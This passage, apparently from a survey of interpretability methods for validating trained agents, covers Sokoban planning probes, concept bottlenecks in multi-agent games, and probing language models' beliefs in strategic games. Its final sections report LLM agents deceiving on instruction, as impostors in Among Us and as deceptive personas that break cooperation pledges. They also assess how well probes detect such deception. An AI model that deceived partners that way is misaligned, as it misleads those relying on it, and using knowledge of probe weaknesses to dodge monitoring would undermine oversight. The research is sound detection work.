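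In most cases the agent also returned to a better plan once the edits imposing a poor one stopped. A high success rate on levels with two workable routes therefore doesn't mean that an engineer can make the agent do anything. The box map clearly guides behaviour, but the evidence that the agent map does too is much weaker outside the specially built levels.

### What the weights revealed

None of these experiments showed how the network computes its plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. It has the same design as the one Bush and colleagues probed but was trained separately. The plan was visible without any probe. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carried parts of it, and many of these each represented one direction of movement. A high value in a "box right" channel at a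 given square means that a box there will move right.

They traced how the plan grows in four steps:

- Weights that read the board switch on these channels next to boxes and targets.
- Other weights copy an activation to the next square along, forward from a box or backward from a target. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when something is in the way.
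- Walls produce negative values. The same copying weights carry these back along a failed path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge.
- Where two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger wins.

The researchers also broke individual parts of this mechanism. When they forced the values at a wall to be positive, the plan ran through the wall. When they removed the weights by which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two alternative routes stayed active together. Wiping the stored values of the 59 plan channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

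This work confirmed that the network searched from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures. The weights also showed that the network held several plans at once and had a way to choose between them. This changed a conclusion from 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign of either and said with low confidence that the network didn't search.

The correction to the probes matters more for validation. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that carried the plan and also on channels that only varied with it. Editing the agent-movement channels themselves redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when using the probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% with the channels and 82.5% with the probe, a difference within the margins of error. The agent probe was thus much less effective than the channels at changing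 the agent's movements, even though it had predicted them fairly well.

The researchers also found from the weights that the network computes something different from what the training rewarded. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move, so shorter routes were worth more, but the plan channels don't record a route's length. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect the box and target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. As with the coin at the end of the level, only a specially built test can distinguish a preference for short routes from a preference for routes that connect first. The difference is harmless here, but the researchers knew which test to build because they had studied the mechanism.

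### What a validator gains

The most direct benefit is being able to predict the agent's moves. On hard levels, the 2024 study's box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This would give an overseer time to stop the agent before an irreversible push. However, the figure excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming and a hasty push can do the most damage.

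In Sokoban, a tester could predict the agent's moves more easily by running it in a copy of the game. The prediction would be exact because the game is deterministic and Bush and colleagues' trained agent always takes its top-rated move. A decoded plan is more useful where no accurate simulator exists, or where running one takes too long.

Decoding an agent's plan can also help tell a bad plan from bad execution, which is hard to do from a log of moves. Bush and colleagues built another 200 corridor levels, all of which the agent failed when it had no extra time to think. It solved the vast majority after a few steps of thinking. They then gave it no extra time and instead wrote an arrow into its plan, either for entering the corridor or for pushing the near box aside. With some of these edits, the agent solved levels it had otherwise failed. It could therefore carry out a good plan but lacked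 the time to finish one, and an engineer who saw only the blocked corridor might have retrained the wrong part.

The effect depended on which layer they changed. In the second layer, the arrow for entering the corridor worked well, but the arrow for pushing the box aside did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box arrow was much more effective than the corridor arrow. Bush and colleagues take this as a hint that the network detects conflicts between plans around the second layer and still adjusts box routes in the third.

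In other cases, the plan explains behaviour that looks like a fault. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these loops began in the first five moves. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels, and it then improved faster than usual. Holding the agent still for six steps beforehand removed about 75% of the early loops. The loops mostly gave the agent more time to compute, so a developer who penalised them might have made it worse.

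Understanding the mechanism let Taufeeque and colleagues fix one of the agent's failures. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and to run it on larger ones they had to replace its output stage with a small probe that reads the next action. The agent failed simple zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long it had to think. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.2 kept longer plans stable, and it then solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A factor of 1.4 was enough for a 40-by-40 level.

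### How far the method reaches

Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the board is a grid, the network's activations form a matching grid, and a push has local effects. Researchers could therefore guess that each square would hold its own part of the plan. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would probably fail for many other agents, such as a network without convolutional layers that controls a simulated robot. They did find preliminary signs of similar plans in a more conventional network playing Sokoban, where the plan developed from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick.

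The probe can output only one of four directions or "never", so it can't identify any other kind of plan. Its training labels also come from what the agent eventually did, but some of the most interesting readings are of plans that the agent dropped, so a high F1 score doesn't show that those readings are correct. Better evidence for them comes from the weights, where rival routes are visible side by side, although the researchers could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels and left them unlabeled.

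Choosing the right concepts was harder in a second game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase. They found little with the label that had worked in Sokoban, the direction in which the agent would next enter each square. After some experimenting, they got better results by labelling each square by whether the agent would visit it within 16 steps. But the agent often seemed to plan as far as a particular object, such as a pill or an edible ghost, rather than a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers concluded that their labels only correlated with whatever the network was using to plan.

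## Who contributes what in a trained team

The Sokoban agent worked alone, so any level it solved was its own work. When agents trained as a team share one reward, as they often do, a good score doesn't show which of them earned it. One agent may do nothing while its teammates earn the reward, and researchers call such an agent lazy. Or all the agents may contribute without responding to one another, which an engineer would want to know before replacing one of them.

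Counting what each agent achieves can also mislead. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of pursuers to catch an evader for a shared reward. Most of the pursuers learned to herd the evader towards one designated teammate, which made the capture, so counting captures would have understated the herders' contribution.

### Forcing decisions through named concepts

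Grupen built agents with a concept bottleneck to find out which agents depend on which others. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a network to base its decision on named, human-readable quantities. The idea comes from image classification, where a model that grades arthritis from a scan, for example, first estimates the joint spacing and the presence of bone spurs, then bases its grade on those estimates alone.

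A concept bottleneck policy works the same way:

- From its observation oᵢ, agent i computes estimates ĉᵢ = f(oᵢ) of a fixed list of concepts, such as its own position, its teammate's orientation and whether the teammate is carrying soup.
- A second part of the network chooses the action aᵢ from those estimates alone, with probability π(aᵢ | ĉᵢ).
- During training, the simulator supplies the true value cⱼ of each concept, and the network is adjusted to reduce the loss

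L = L_RL + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(cⱼ, ĉⱼ).

L_RL is the usual loss based on reward. Lⱼ is the error on concept j, such as the squared error for a numeric concept, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. These errors don't affect the reward, so an agent earns no extra reward by staying in places where the concepts are easy to predict.

Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ, from 0.01 to 10. Policies with λ up to 0.5 earned as much reward as ordinary ones. Reward fell above 0.75, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every environment except the simplest.

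A network trained to estimate named concepts could still encode other useful information in small variations of the estimates, a problem known as concept leakage. To measure it, Grupen replaced every estimate with the true value, which would remove any such information. The reward fell only slightly, so there was probably only a little leakage. However, this check used a river-cleaning game, not the kitchen game that produced the main findings on coordination.

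### Overwriting what one agent knows about another

The bottleneck makes a simple experiment possible, called concept intervention. The researcher replaces an agent's estimate ĉⱼ with a fixed value c̄ⱼ, leaves everything else alone and measures

average total reward with ĉⱼ − average total reward with c̄ⱼ.

If the team shares its reward, a large difference means that the team's success depended on that agent having that piece of information. The design fixes in advance where that information is located, whereas researchers using the Sokoban probes had to find where the network stored its plan before they could edit it.

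To test for coordination, Grupen overwrote all of an agent's estimates about its teammate. The agents played Collaborative Cooking, in which they fetch tomatoes, cook them and deliver soup. One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, and teams trained there learned different strategies. In one team, an agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other carried dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting the teammate estimates made this team's reward collapse. In another team, each agent cooked alone on its own side, and overwriting the estimates did not lower the reward.

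The intervention's average effect across many teams showed how much coordination a kitchen required. Where a divider forced the agents to pass items to each other, every team's reward fell close to zero. In two kitchens where passing items was efficient but optional, the reward dropped substantially, but not to zero.

Grupen then overwrote one estimate at a time in the teams that did coordinate, and only the teammate's orientation made a difference. This was surprising because position should seemingly matter too, so Grupen ran two follow-up checks. The first fixed the orientation estimate at each of the four compass directions, using values the network had produced. The reward fell whether or not the teammate often faced that way, which makes it less likely that the agent was just reacting to a strange input. In the second, new teams trained without orientation on the concept list came to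 depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

The second result suggests that teams settle on one narrow cue, which Grupen links to the poor performance of such agents with unfamiliar partners. It also shows that the answer depends on which concepts the designer listed. Overwriting one estimate at a time can also miss redundant information, because if position and another concept each give the agent enough information, losing either one doesn't hurt its performance. The effect appears only when both estimates are overwritten, just as some effects in Schelling's model appear only when two parameters change together.

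The test also misses coordination that doesn't depend on information about teammates. In the pursuit game, Grupen also trained three pursuers that couldn't see each other, and they coordinated by each always approaching from a fixed side. They could catch an evader slightly faster than themselves, which pursuers chasing independently could not. Overwriting teammate estimates can't disrupt such a team, because its agents don't have any. A result of zero therefore rules out agents reacting to each other, but not a fixed division of labour. The two cooks on opposite sides of the kitchen may have such a division.

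Reactions between agents also leave traces in their behaviour. In the pursuit game, Grupen measured the mutual information between one agent's action and a teammate's next action,

I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) = Σ P(aᵢ, aⱼ) log [ P(aᵢ, aⱼ) / (P(aᵢ) P(aⱼ)) ],

which is zero if the two are independent. Pursuers that could see each other reached an average of up to 0.375 bits per step, against at most 0.15 for the strategies used as comparisons. A validator can compute this from a log without opening the network. However, two agents may also move together because both are following the evader, and the measure doesn't identify the cue they use. Concept intervention is more informative on both points.

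### Lazy agents and roles

The test for laziness overwrites an agent's estimates about itself, including its position and orientation. An agent doing useful work needs these estimates to continue, so overwriting them should lower the team's reward. Grupen compared three teams. The reward fell sharply in the team where both agents contributed, and didn't change when the overwritten estimates belonged to an agent that never moved. In the third team, only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace, and the reward fell slightly but noticeably.

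Grupen treats that small drop as an intermediate degree of laziness. But an agent that no longer knows where it is may also collide with its partner, and the lost reward would then measure the damage it does when disoriented rather than the work it did before. Making the agent stand still and comparing scores would help distinguish the two explanations, and it requires no access to the network. Spotting an agent that never moves doesn't require interpretability either. Interpretability is more useful for agents that are active but unproductive.

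Intervention can also identify roles. Grupen ran interventions at intervals during training in Capture the Flag, where two red agents played two blue ones. At one point the red team went from losing reward to gaining it, but the score didn't show what had changed. Overwriting the first red agent's estimates hurt the team only if they concerned that agent itself, one of the blue agents or the red flag. Overwriting any of the second red agent's estimates about a player or a flag hurt the team. The pattern suggested a defender and an attacker, and a recording confirmed that one agent stayed at the red base while the other fetched the blue flag. Watching the recording would have been enough here, but intervention can be automated and repeated throughout training.

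### Tracing dependence through a larger group

With more agents, the number of agent-and-concept pairs grows quickly, and an intervention on one agent can hurt another indirectly. Grupen therefore built a graph of the results. Each row of a table X holds the outcome of one intervention, such as the average reward of every agent. For each row r, a regression tries to reproduce the outcome from all the other rows:

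minimise ‖X_r − X_rest β‖² + α‖β‖₁.

The second term pushes most of the weights in β to zero. Where a weight survives, the graph links the two interventions.

A hypothetical game illustrates what a link in the graph means. Two agents each choose a lever and earn a point for the correct one. If both choose correctly, Agent 1 can earn another point by picking the correct one of two doors. Overwriting Agent 1's knowledge of the doors makes it guess, so it loses half a point on average. Overwriting Agent 2's knowledge of the levers means that Agent 1 reaches the doors only half the time, so Agent 1 again loses half a point on average. The graph's link between these two interventions shows that Agent 1's success at the doors depends on Agent 2.

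In Clean Up, agents harvest fruit that grows only if someone cleans a river. When Grupen overwrote estimates, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 moved together, both agents were idle more often, and they ended up closer to each other. The graph had no link between what either agent knew about the other, even though these changes suggested that the two had been coordinating. It did strongly link two of Agent 1's own estimates: the location of the nearest pollution and the orientation of Agent 4.

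According to Grupen, Agent 4 regularly left its patch to clean the river, and Agent 1 used both cues to decide when to move into the patch and eat the fruit that then appeared there. Without either cue, Agent 1's behaviour broke down and it collided with Agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 had been in each other's way, and Agent 1 actually relied on Agent 4. This also confirms that an intervention can lower a teammate's reward by causing a collision, which is the difficulty with the laziness test.

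The graph narrowed the search, but it couldn't provide this explanation on its own. A link means only that two interventions had similar outcomes. When rewards are the outcome, each regression also has only one data point per agent but a possible weight for every other intervention, so quite different graphs could fit about equally well. The link is more credible because it also appeared when Grupen used idle time or the distances between agents instead of rewards.

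### Correcting the estimates on real robots

An overseer can also correct an agent's estimates instead of damaging them. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a game of tag in which a trained team defends a goal against attackers. The concepts the agents estimated were each attacker's relative position and orientation, whether an attacker was within range, which attacker to pursue, and whether the attackers were coming from the left, from the right or at random.

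The experiment compared three designs. The "hard" model chose actions from the concepts alone. The "soft" model had only the last three concepts, plus a side channel that could pass other information to the decision. The baseline had no concepts. The table gives win rates with two robots on each side, before and after a program replaced wrong estimates with correct ones.

| Model | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
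|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 83% | 84% | 25% | 95% |
| Soft | 51% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Baseline | 19% | – | 35% | – |

On the real robots, the baseline had the best uncorrected score, but it had learned to drive in circles while constantly attempting to tag, whatever the attackers did. In this case an observer could see that the strategy was bad, but the score alone didn't show it.

The hard model's recovery from 25% to 95% is more useful for validation. It made sound decisions when it had correct information, so the fault lay in the part that estimates the concepts, which worked poorly after the move from simulation to real robots. Correcting only position and orientation raised the win rate to 80%, while correcting only the other three concepts left it at 20%. Each condition had 20 real games. A motion-capture system tracked every robot, which made the correct values easy to obtain, but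 a robot working outside a laboratory would rarely have such a source of corrections.

Zabounidis and colleagues also forced individual concepts to particular values in simulation. When they set the values to indicate that the attackers were coming from the left, the defenders moved left. Giving both defenders the same target lowered their win rate, which shows that the team won partly by dividing the attackers between the defenders.

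### Concepts without labels

Both methods depend on someone listing the concepts and a simulator supplying their true values. Later work has tried to relax this. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the bottleneck in the mixing network, the component that combines the agents' separate estimates of future reward into one for the team during training. Each of its 16 concepts has an activation probability p and contributes

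Q̂ = p Q⁺ + (1 − p) Q⁻,

where Q⁺ and Q⁻ are the values calculated for the concept being present and absent.

In a battle from the strategy game StarCraft II, the method assigned a high contribution to a unit under heavy attack and a strongly negative one after the unit had died. A dead unit can't act, so the negative number can't describe its behavior. These contributions are better treated as weights in a calculation than as measured effects on the team. Ge and colleagues also describe overwriting a concept after training but report no scores for it. During play, each agent picks its action from its own values, and the design keeps the mixing network consistent with those choices. Overwriting a concept in the mixing network would therefore change the predicted team reward without changing what the agents do.

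*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun et al., 2026) instead places the concepts inside the agents, where they do affect actions. Each agent has 16 unlabelled slots, and training requires that a decoder can rebuild the agent's observation from them. After training, the researchers named a slot after the part of the observation whose reconstruction was most sensitive to it. One slot corresponded to the first enemy. In a sample episode, the slot's activation fell as that enemy moved away, rose as it returned and dropped sharply when it died.

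They then forced single slots permanently on or off in a battle between three allied units and five enemies. The unmodified team won every game.

| What the slot tracks | Win rate, forced off | Win rate, forced on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
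| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The agents clearly use some of these slots, but each figure comes from only ten games. Six wins in ten is compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 30% and 80%, so only the largest differences are informative. The slots' names are also uncertain, because all five enemies are of the same type, yet losing the slot for the third was fatal and losing the slot for the fifth was not. The slot for enemy 3 may carry information that its name leaves out.

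The teammate slots mattered least, which by Grupen's test would suggest that the agents hardly reacted to each other. Sun and colleagues describe cooperation with a dependency score, which they calculate from how strongly the network weights pairs of concepts. While one unit chased an enemy with another's support, the supporting unit's score for its partner rose to 0.541. An even split between two teammates would be 0.5. Without an intervention to test it, a change that small is weak evidence of who depends on whom.

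*Prism* (2026) also gives reason to distrust such internal weights. It studied a single agent that plays the board game Go through a concept bottleneck, and how often a concept was active turned out to be a poor guide to its importance. Replacing the agent's moves with random ones whenever its most common concept was active, in 33% of positions, lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept active in 15.4% of positions lowered it from 100% to 51.8%.

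### Build interpretability in, or analyse the network afterwards?

Poupart and colleagues argue for analysing trained networks as they are, which they call direct interpretability, rather than relying on designs with built-in interpretability. They contend that such designs are hard to scale to many agents, often reduce performance and fail to capture behaviour that emerges in training. Engineers also often can't redesign an existing system.

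The experiments above don't support the last two criticisms. Grupen's policies matched ordinary ones when λ was small, and the hard model in the tag game easily beat its baseline in simulation. Grupen also found roles and dependencies nobody had designed. But these were small games with convenient concepts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) acknowledges that most work on concept bottlenecks assumes concepts that are easy to perceive and define, and calls for studies of whether people benefit from them. An incomplete concept list can badly hurt performance. In the tag game, removing position and orientation from the hard model's list cut its win rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a side channel recovered part of the loss, but an overseer can't read or correct what passes through it.

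A stronger objection to bottlenecks is that a company with a team of agents already in use would have to train a second team with a bottleneck. The two teams might not work the same way, so an explanation of the second could easily be wrong about the first. Grupen's cooking agents learned different strategies in the same kitchen, and dropping one concept from the list changed the cue they relied on.

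Analysing the original avoids this, but the results are harder to check. Poupart and colleagues concede that explanations produced after training can be illusory, often have limited predictive power and usually can't be compared with a known correct explanation. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) adds that methods for ranking an agent's inputs typically explain one decision at a time, while methods that summarise long-term behaviour need too much computation for large groups. Probes, like bottlenecks, also depend on a choice of concepts.

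For a team still in development, a bottleneck is probably worth the effort if the important concepts are known and the simulator can label them. For a finished system, the practical choice is to analyse the network and then test the result by intervening on it. Poupart and colleagues suggest several uses for such analysis:

- **Team identification** means grouping agents with similar roles or policies, for instance by comparing their activations.
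- **Contribution** means dividing the team's reward among its members. Because Shapley values are expensive to compute, the paper suggests tracing relevance backwards through the network instead.
- **Message decoding** means working out what signals mean when agents have developed them in training, perhaps by altering a message and observing the response.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained linear probes on the memory of agents that play Overcooked, another cooperative cooking game, to test whether that memory encoded a partner's speed or competence. The comparisons included agents without memory, agents trained with only one partner and agents that couldn't influence their partner. As the title indicates, the agents did not model their partners in every condition. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*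 (2026) tested for the same ability by having an Overcooked agent predict the next state of the game and inferring where it expected its partner to move. This test works only for agents that can predict the game's next state.

Poupart and colleagues proposed using sparse autoencoders to identify teams. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders found role-playing patterns in the training of language-model agents for the negotiation game Diplomacy. It also notes that simpler methods can match or beat these autoencoders at detecting concepts. Decoding messages may be the hardest of the proposed uses, because there is no dictionary for signals that agents invent. Poupart and colleagues expect that the analysis might reduce to finding patterns and matching similar messages between agents.

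## Beliefs and intentions of language models playing strategic games

Agents built on language models send each other messages in ordinary language, so engineers can read them. But the messages may not match what a model has computed or what it is about to do. To check for a mismatch, engineers need an independent way to know what an agent believes or intends, which is hard to get for things like its beliefs about a customer or its plans for a file.

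In a game, the experimenter deals the cards, sets the payoffs, programs the opponent and assigns the roles, so every hidden quantity has a known correct value. Researchers can score both a reading of the model's activations and the model's answer to a direct question against that value.

### Probing a model and asking it

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared the two approaches in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used three kinds of game:

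- **Repeated matrix games.** The model and a programmed opponent choose A or B at the same time. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probabilities with which the opponent plays A and B.
- **Poker.** Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet over up to three rounds. The highest card still in play wins.
- **The Chameleon.** Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

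The internal probe was linear and used the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. For the verbal probe, the researchers added a question to the same prompt, such as which card an opponent was most likely to hold.

The internal probe was more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden quantities: the opponent's strategy, an opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the equilibrium of a matrix game (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone). The models' answers were sometimes barely better than always guessing the most common value. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers couldn't use an ordinary trained probe. They instead measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's representation of each candidate word.

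Sobotka and colleagues define a model's "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate of a hidden quantity that a linear probe can extract just before the model acts. This definition does not require the model to use that estimate.

A linear predictor was trained on the facts stated in the prompt, including the payoffs and past moves, to check that the probe wasn't working out the answers itself. It predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, because counting past moves is almost enough to identify the strategy. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two possible types of opponent the model faced, while the probe did well above chance on both. The network must therefore have combined the facts in a way that a linear predictor could not. An ordinary program could still calculate the equilibrium exactly from the payoffs, so the baseline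 doesn't show that the activations were needed to find it.

The comparison with the verbal probe is uneven because the internal probe learned from thousands of labelled games, whereas the model had to answer without seeing any solved examples. Some of the gap may come from that training. The result shows that the activations contain information missing from the model's answers, but the model wasn't necessarily withholding it.

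### When evidence doesn't become an accurate belief

Sobotka and colleagues divide a decision into two steps, from observations to beliefs and from beliefs to actions. They tested the first by making the opponent's type harder to identify. In the simplest version, the prompt gave each opponent type's probability of playing A, and the model only had to compare these with past moves. Linear probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to work out the equilibrium strategies first, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more powerful, nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the linear probe's simplicity doesn't fully explain it.

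They also measured whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each move. Let b_t(1) and b_t(2) be the probabilities that the model assigns to the two types after round t, and π₁(a) and π₂(a) the probabilities that each type plays the observed action a. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, requires

log [b_t(1) / b_t(2)] − log [b_{t−1}(1) / b_{t−1}(2)] = log [π₁(a) / π₂(a)].

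One prompt describes a first type that plays A with probability 0.28 and a second that plays it with probability 0.63. Seeing A should multiply the odds on the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, so a player who initially gave the first type a 50% chance should lower that to about 31%.

According to the probe, Llama's belief updates were roughly the right size in early rounds but too small in later ones. The correlation between the observed and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn of the other two games. The models' stated beliefs also became less coherent over time, so the decline is unlikely to be only a fault of the probe.

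If an agent fails at this link, its developer could try changing how it keeps track of evidence, for instance by giving it a running tally or room to reason in writing. Short tests can miss the failure, since the updates may go wrong only after several rounds. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned on a scratchpad before answering, identified the opponent's type more accurately with red and blue rounds than without them, and their stated beliefs lost coherence more slowly than those of the other models.

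However, a belief that a probe can't find may not need fixing. In a variant where the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best action in 94% of the games where the opponent's type was hardest to decode. It may have worked directly from the payoffs and past moves without identifying the type.

### When an accurate belief doesn't change the action

The second link is easier to score because the correct action follows from the belief. If the model believes that the opponent will play a′ with probability b(a′), and u(a, a′) is its own payoff from playing a against a′, its best response is

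a* = argmaxₐ Σ b(a′) u(a, a′).

In an invented example, a model believes that its opponent will play A with probability 0.7. The model's payoffs are 2 for A against A, 9 for A against B, 6 for B against A and 3 for B against B. Its expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 for playing A and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 for playing B, so it should play B. If it plays A 80% of the time, it earns 4.3 points a round on average, 0.8 less than if it always played B, even though its belief implies that B is the better choice.

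Sobotka and colleagues found that the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of matrix games. This percentage is a poor measure of how much the model lost, because it includes games where the model gave the worse action only a small probability. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and responding optimally to its decoded belief would have recovered 96.2% of the remainder.

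An engineer could have found most of this loss without a probe. The payoff test concerns the opponent's strategy, which the prompt-only predictor recovered almost as well as the probe did. Counting the opponent's past moves and calculating the best response would expose similar mistakes. The probe also helps locate the failure, because it shows that the information was available inside the network when the model chose, so giving such a model a clearer history would probably not help much.

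One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but when it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference remained when B was listed first, so it was for the letter rather than the position. Any developer can easily test for this by swapping the labels.

The researchers also steered the models by adding the probe's weights to the activations. In matrix games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against the corresponding real opponent in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the effect was close to chance. Weak steering could mean that the model uses its belief poorly, or that its choices depend on a richer representation than the probe captures. The Sokoban network is an example of the second, since intervening on its agent-movement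 channels redirected the agent far more often than steering with the probe did.

Reading the models' beliefs from their activations and writing them into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. Ordinary code might calculate the best response more reliably where the payoffs are known. The gap between belief and action depends on the model and the game. For GPT-5.4 mini, responding optimally to its own stated belief would have improved the payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

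Developers can also track beliefs outside the model. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built software that estimated each player's role in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Giving these estimates to the agents raised the villagers' win rate from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 matched pairs of games. But the agents' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time. Giving the estimates to the werewolves alone also helped the villagers more than giving them to the villagers alone. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause of the improvement unresolved. A developer who looked only at the win rate would probably have concluded that the agents were following the estimates.

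### Detecting impostors

An intention is harder to score than a card because the experimenter can assign a role or an instruction, but can't directly assign what the agent decides to do with it. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) is an early attempt to score intentions, using a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates complete tasks and try to vote out two impostors, who kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. Each agent's prompt includes its role, and the impostors receive no examples of how to deceive.

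One study trained linear probes on the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4 model and then tested them on a strategic game. The training material was unrelated to the game and included answers to questions given under instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Another language model labelled which moves in the game involved lying or deception. One probe detected lying with an AUROC of 0.94 and deception with an AUROC of 0.99.

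However, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the deception label was "very correlated" with being an impostor. A probe that detected only the role assigned in the prompt would therefore have scored nearly as well. It would also have done slightly worse on lying, as this one did, because impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. The training material doesn't show that the probe detects deception itself, since a probe could learn from it to recognise an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers acknowledge that their methods might work by detecting words associated with the roles.

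They also tested features from sparse autoencoders. One feature, which an automated description linked to promoting honesty, separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But they found no evidence that steering Llama 3.3 70B with such features made impostors more honest. The impostors either carried on as before or, at higher steering strengths, began to hallucinate.

### Broken promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma

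*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) uses a comparison that avoids the problem with roles. Its agents, all running Google's Gemma-3-12B, played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

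Each agent had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. The neutral one received no special instruction, the benevolent one was told to care about its opponent's payoff, and the deceptive one was told that it could consider misleading its opponent. The agents also exchanged short messages. In rounds where they pledged cooperation, deceptive agents defected 83% of the time, neutral agents 1% of the time, and benevolent agents never.

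Given these figures, comparing personas is nearly useless for detecting intent, because a probe could predict most broken promises from the persona in the prompt alone. Tirapongprasert and colleagues therefore kept to the deceptive persona and used the game's deliberate noise, which reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10%. Some of the agent's defections were deliberate, while others were cooperative moves that the noise had reversed.

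When the deceptive persona made a pledge and then defected, the defection was either chosen or accidentally caused by noise. The researchers trained classifiers to tell these cases apart using different kinds of information. This is a much stronger test because the persona, pledge and visible move were the same in both cases, and only the choice before the noise differed.

| What the classifier sees | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
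|---|---|---|
| Activations as the agent states its action | 1.00 | – |
| Literal fields of the prompt | 0.76 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Text of the message | 0.65 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Words and word pairs in the private reasoning | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

The prompt fields included the persona, the opponent's moves, both players' defection rates and the round number. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also list the agent's "decided action". This field presumably held the move after the noise, because a classifier given the choice before the noise could have separated the cases perfectly.

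The perfect score is weaker evidence of a hidden intention than it appears, because the probe used activations from the token where the agent was declaring its action. At that point, the network must already have information about whether it will write "Cooperate" or "Defect" next, so the probe may only have detected the upcoming word. The program running the game needs the same word to carry out the move, and logging it would distinguish choices from accidents without access to the activations.

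The order of events also weakens the claim that the probe detected an intention to deceive. In each round, the agent chose its action and then wrote its message, using a prompt that told it which action it had chosen. At the time of the reading, the agent had decided to defect but had not yet written that round's pledge. The probe could therefore have detected the decision to defect without detecting any plan to lie about it.

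Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents, so every AUROC in the table depends on a small group of cases. A classifier that counts words and word pairs has little chance of learning a subtle difference from 25 examples, so its failure doesn't establish that the agent's reasoning gave no indication of its choice. Having a person or another language model read the reasoning would be a better test. The researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too, and they suggest such causal tests as future work.

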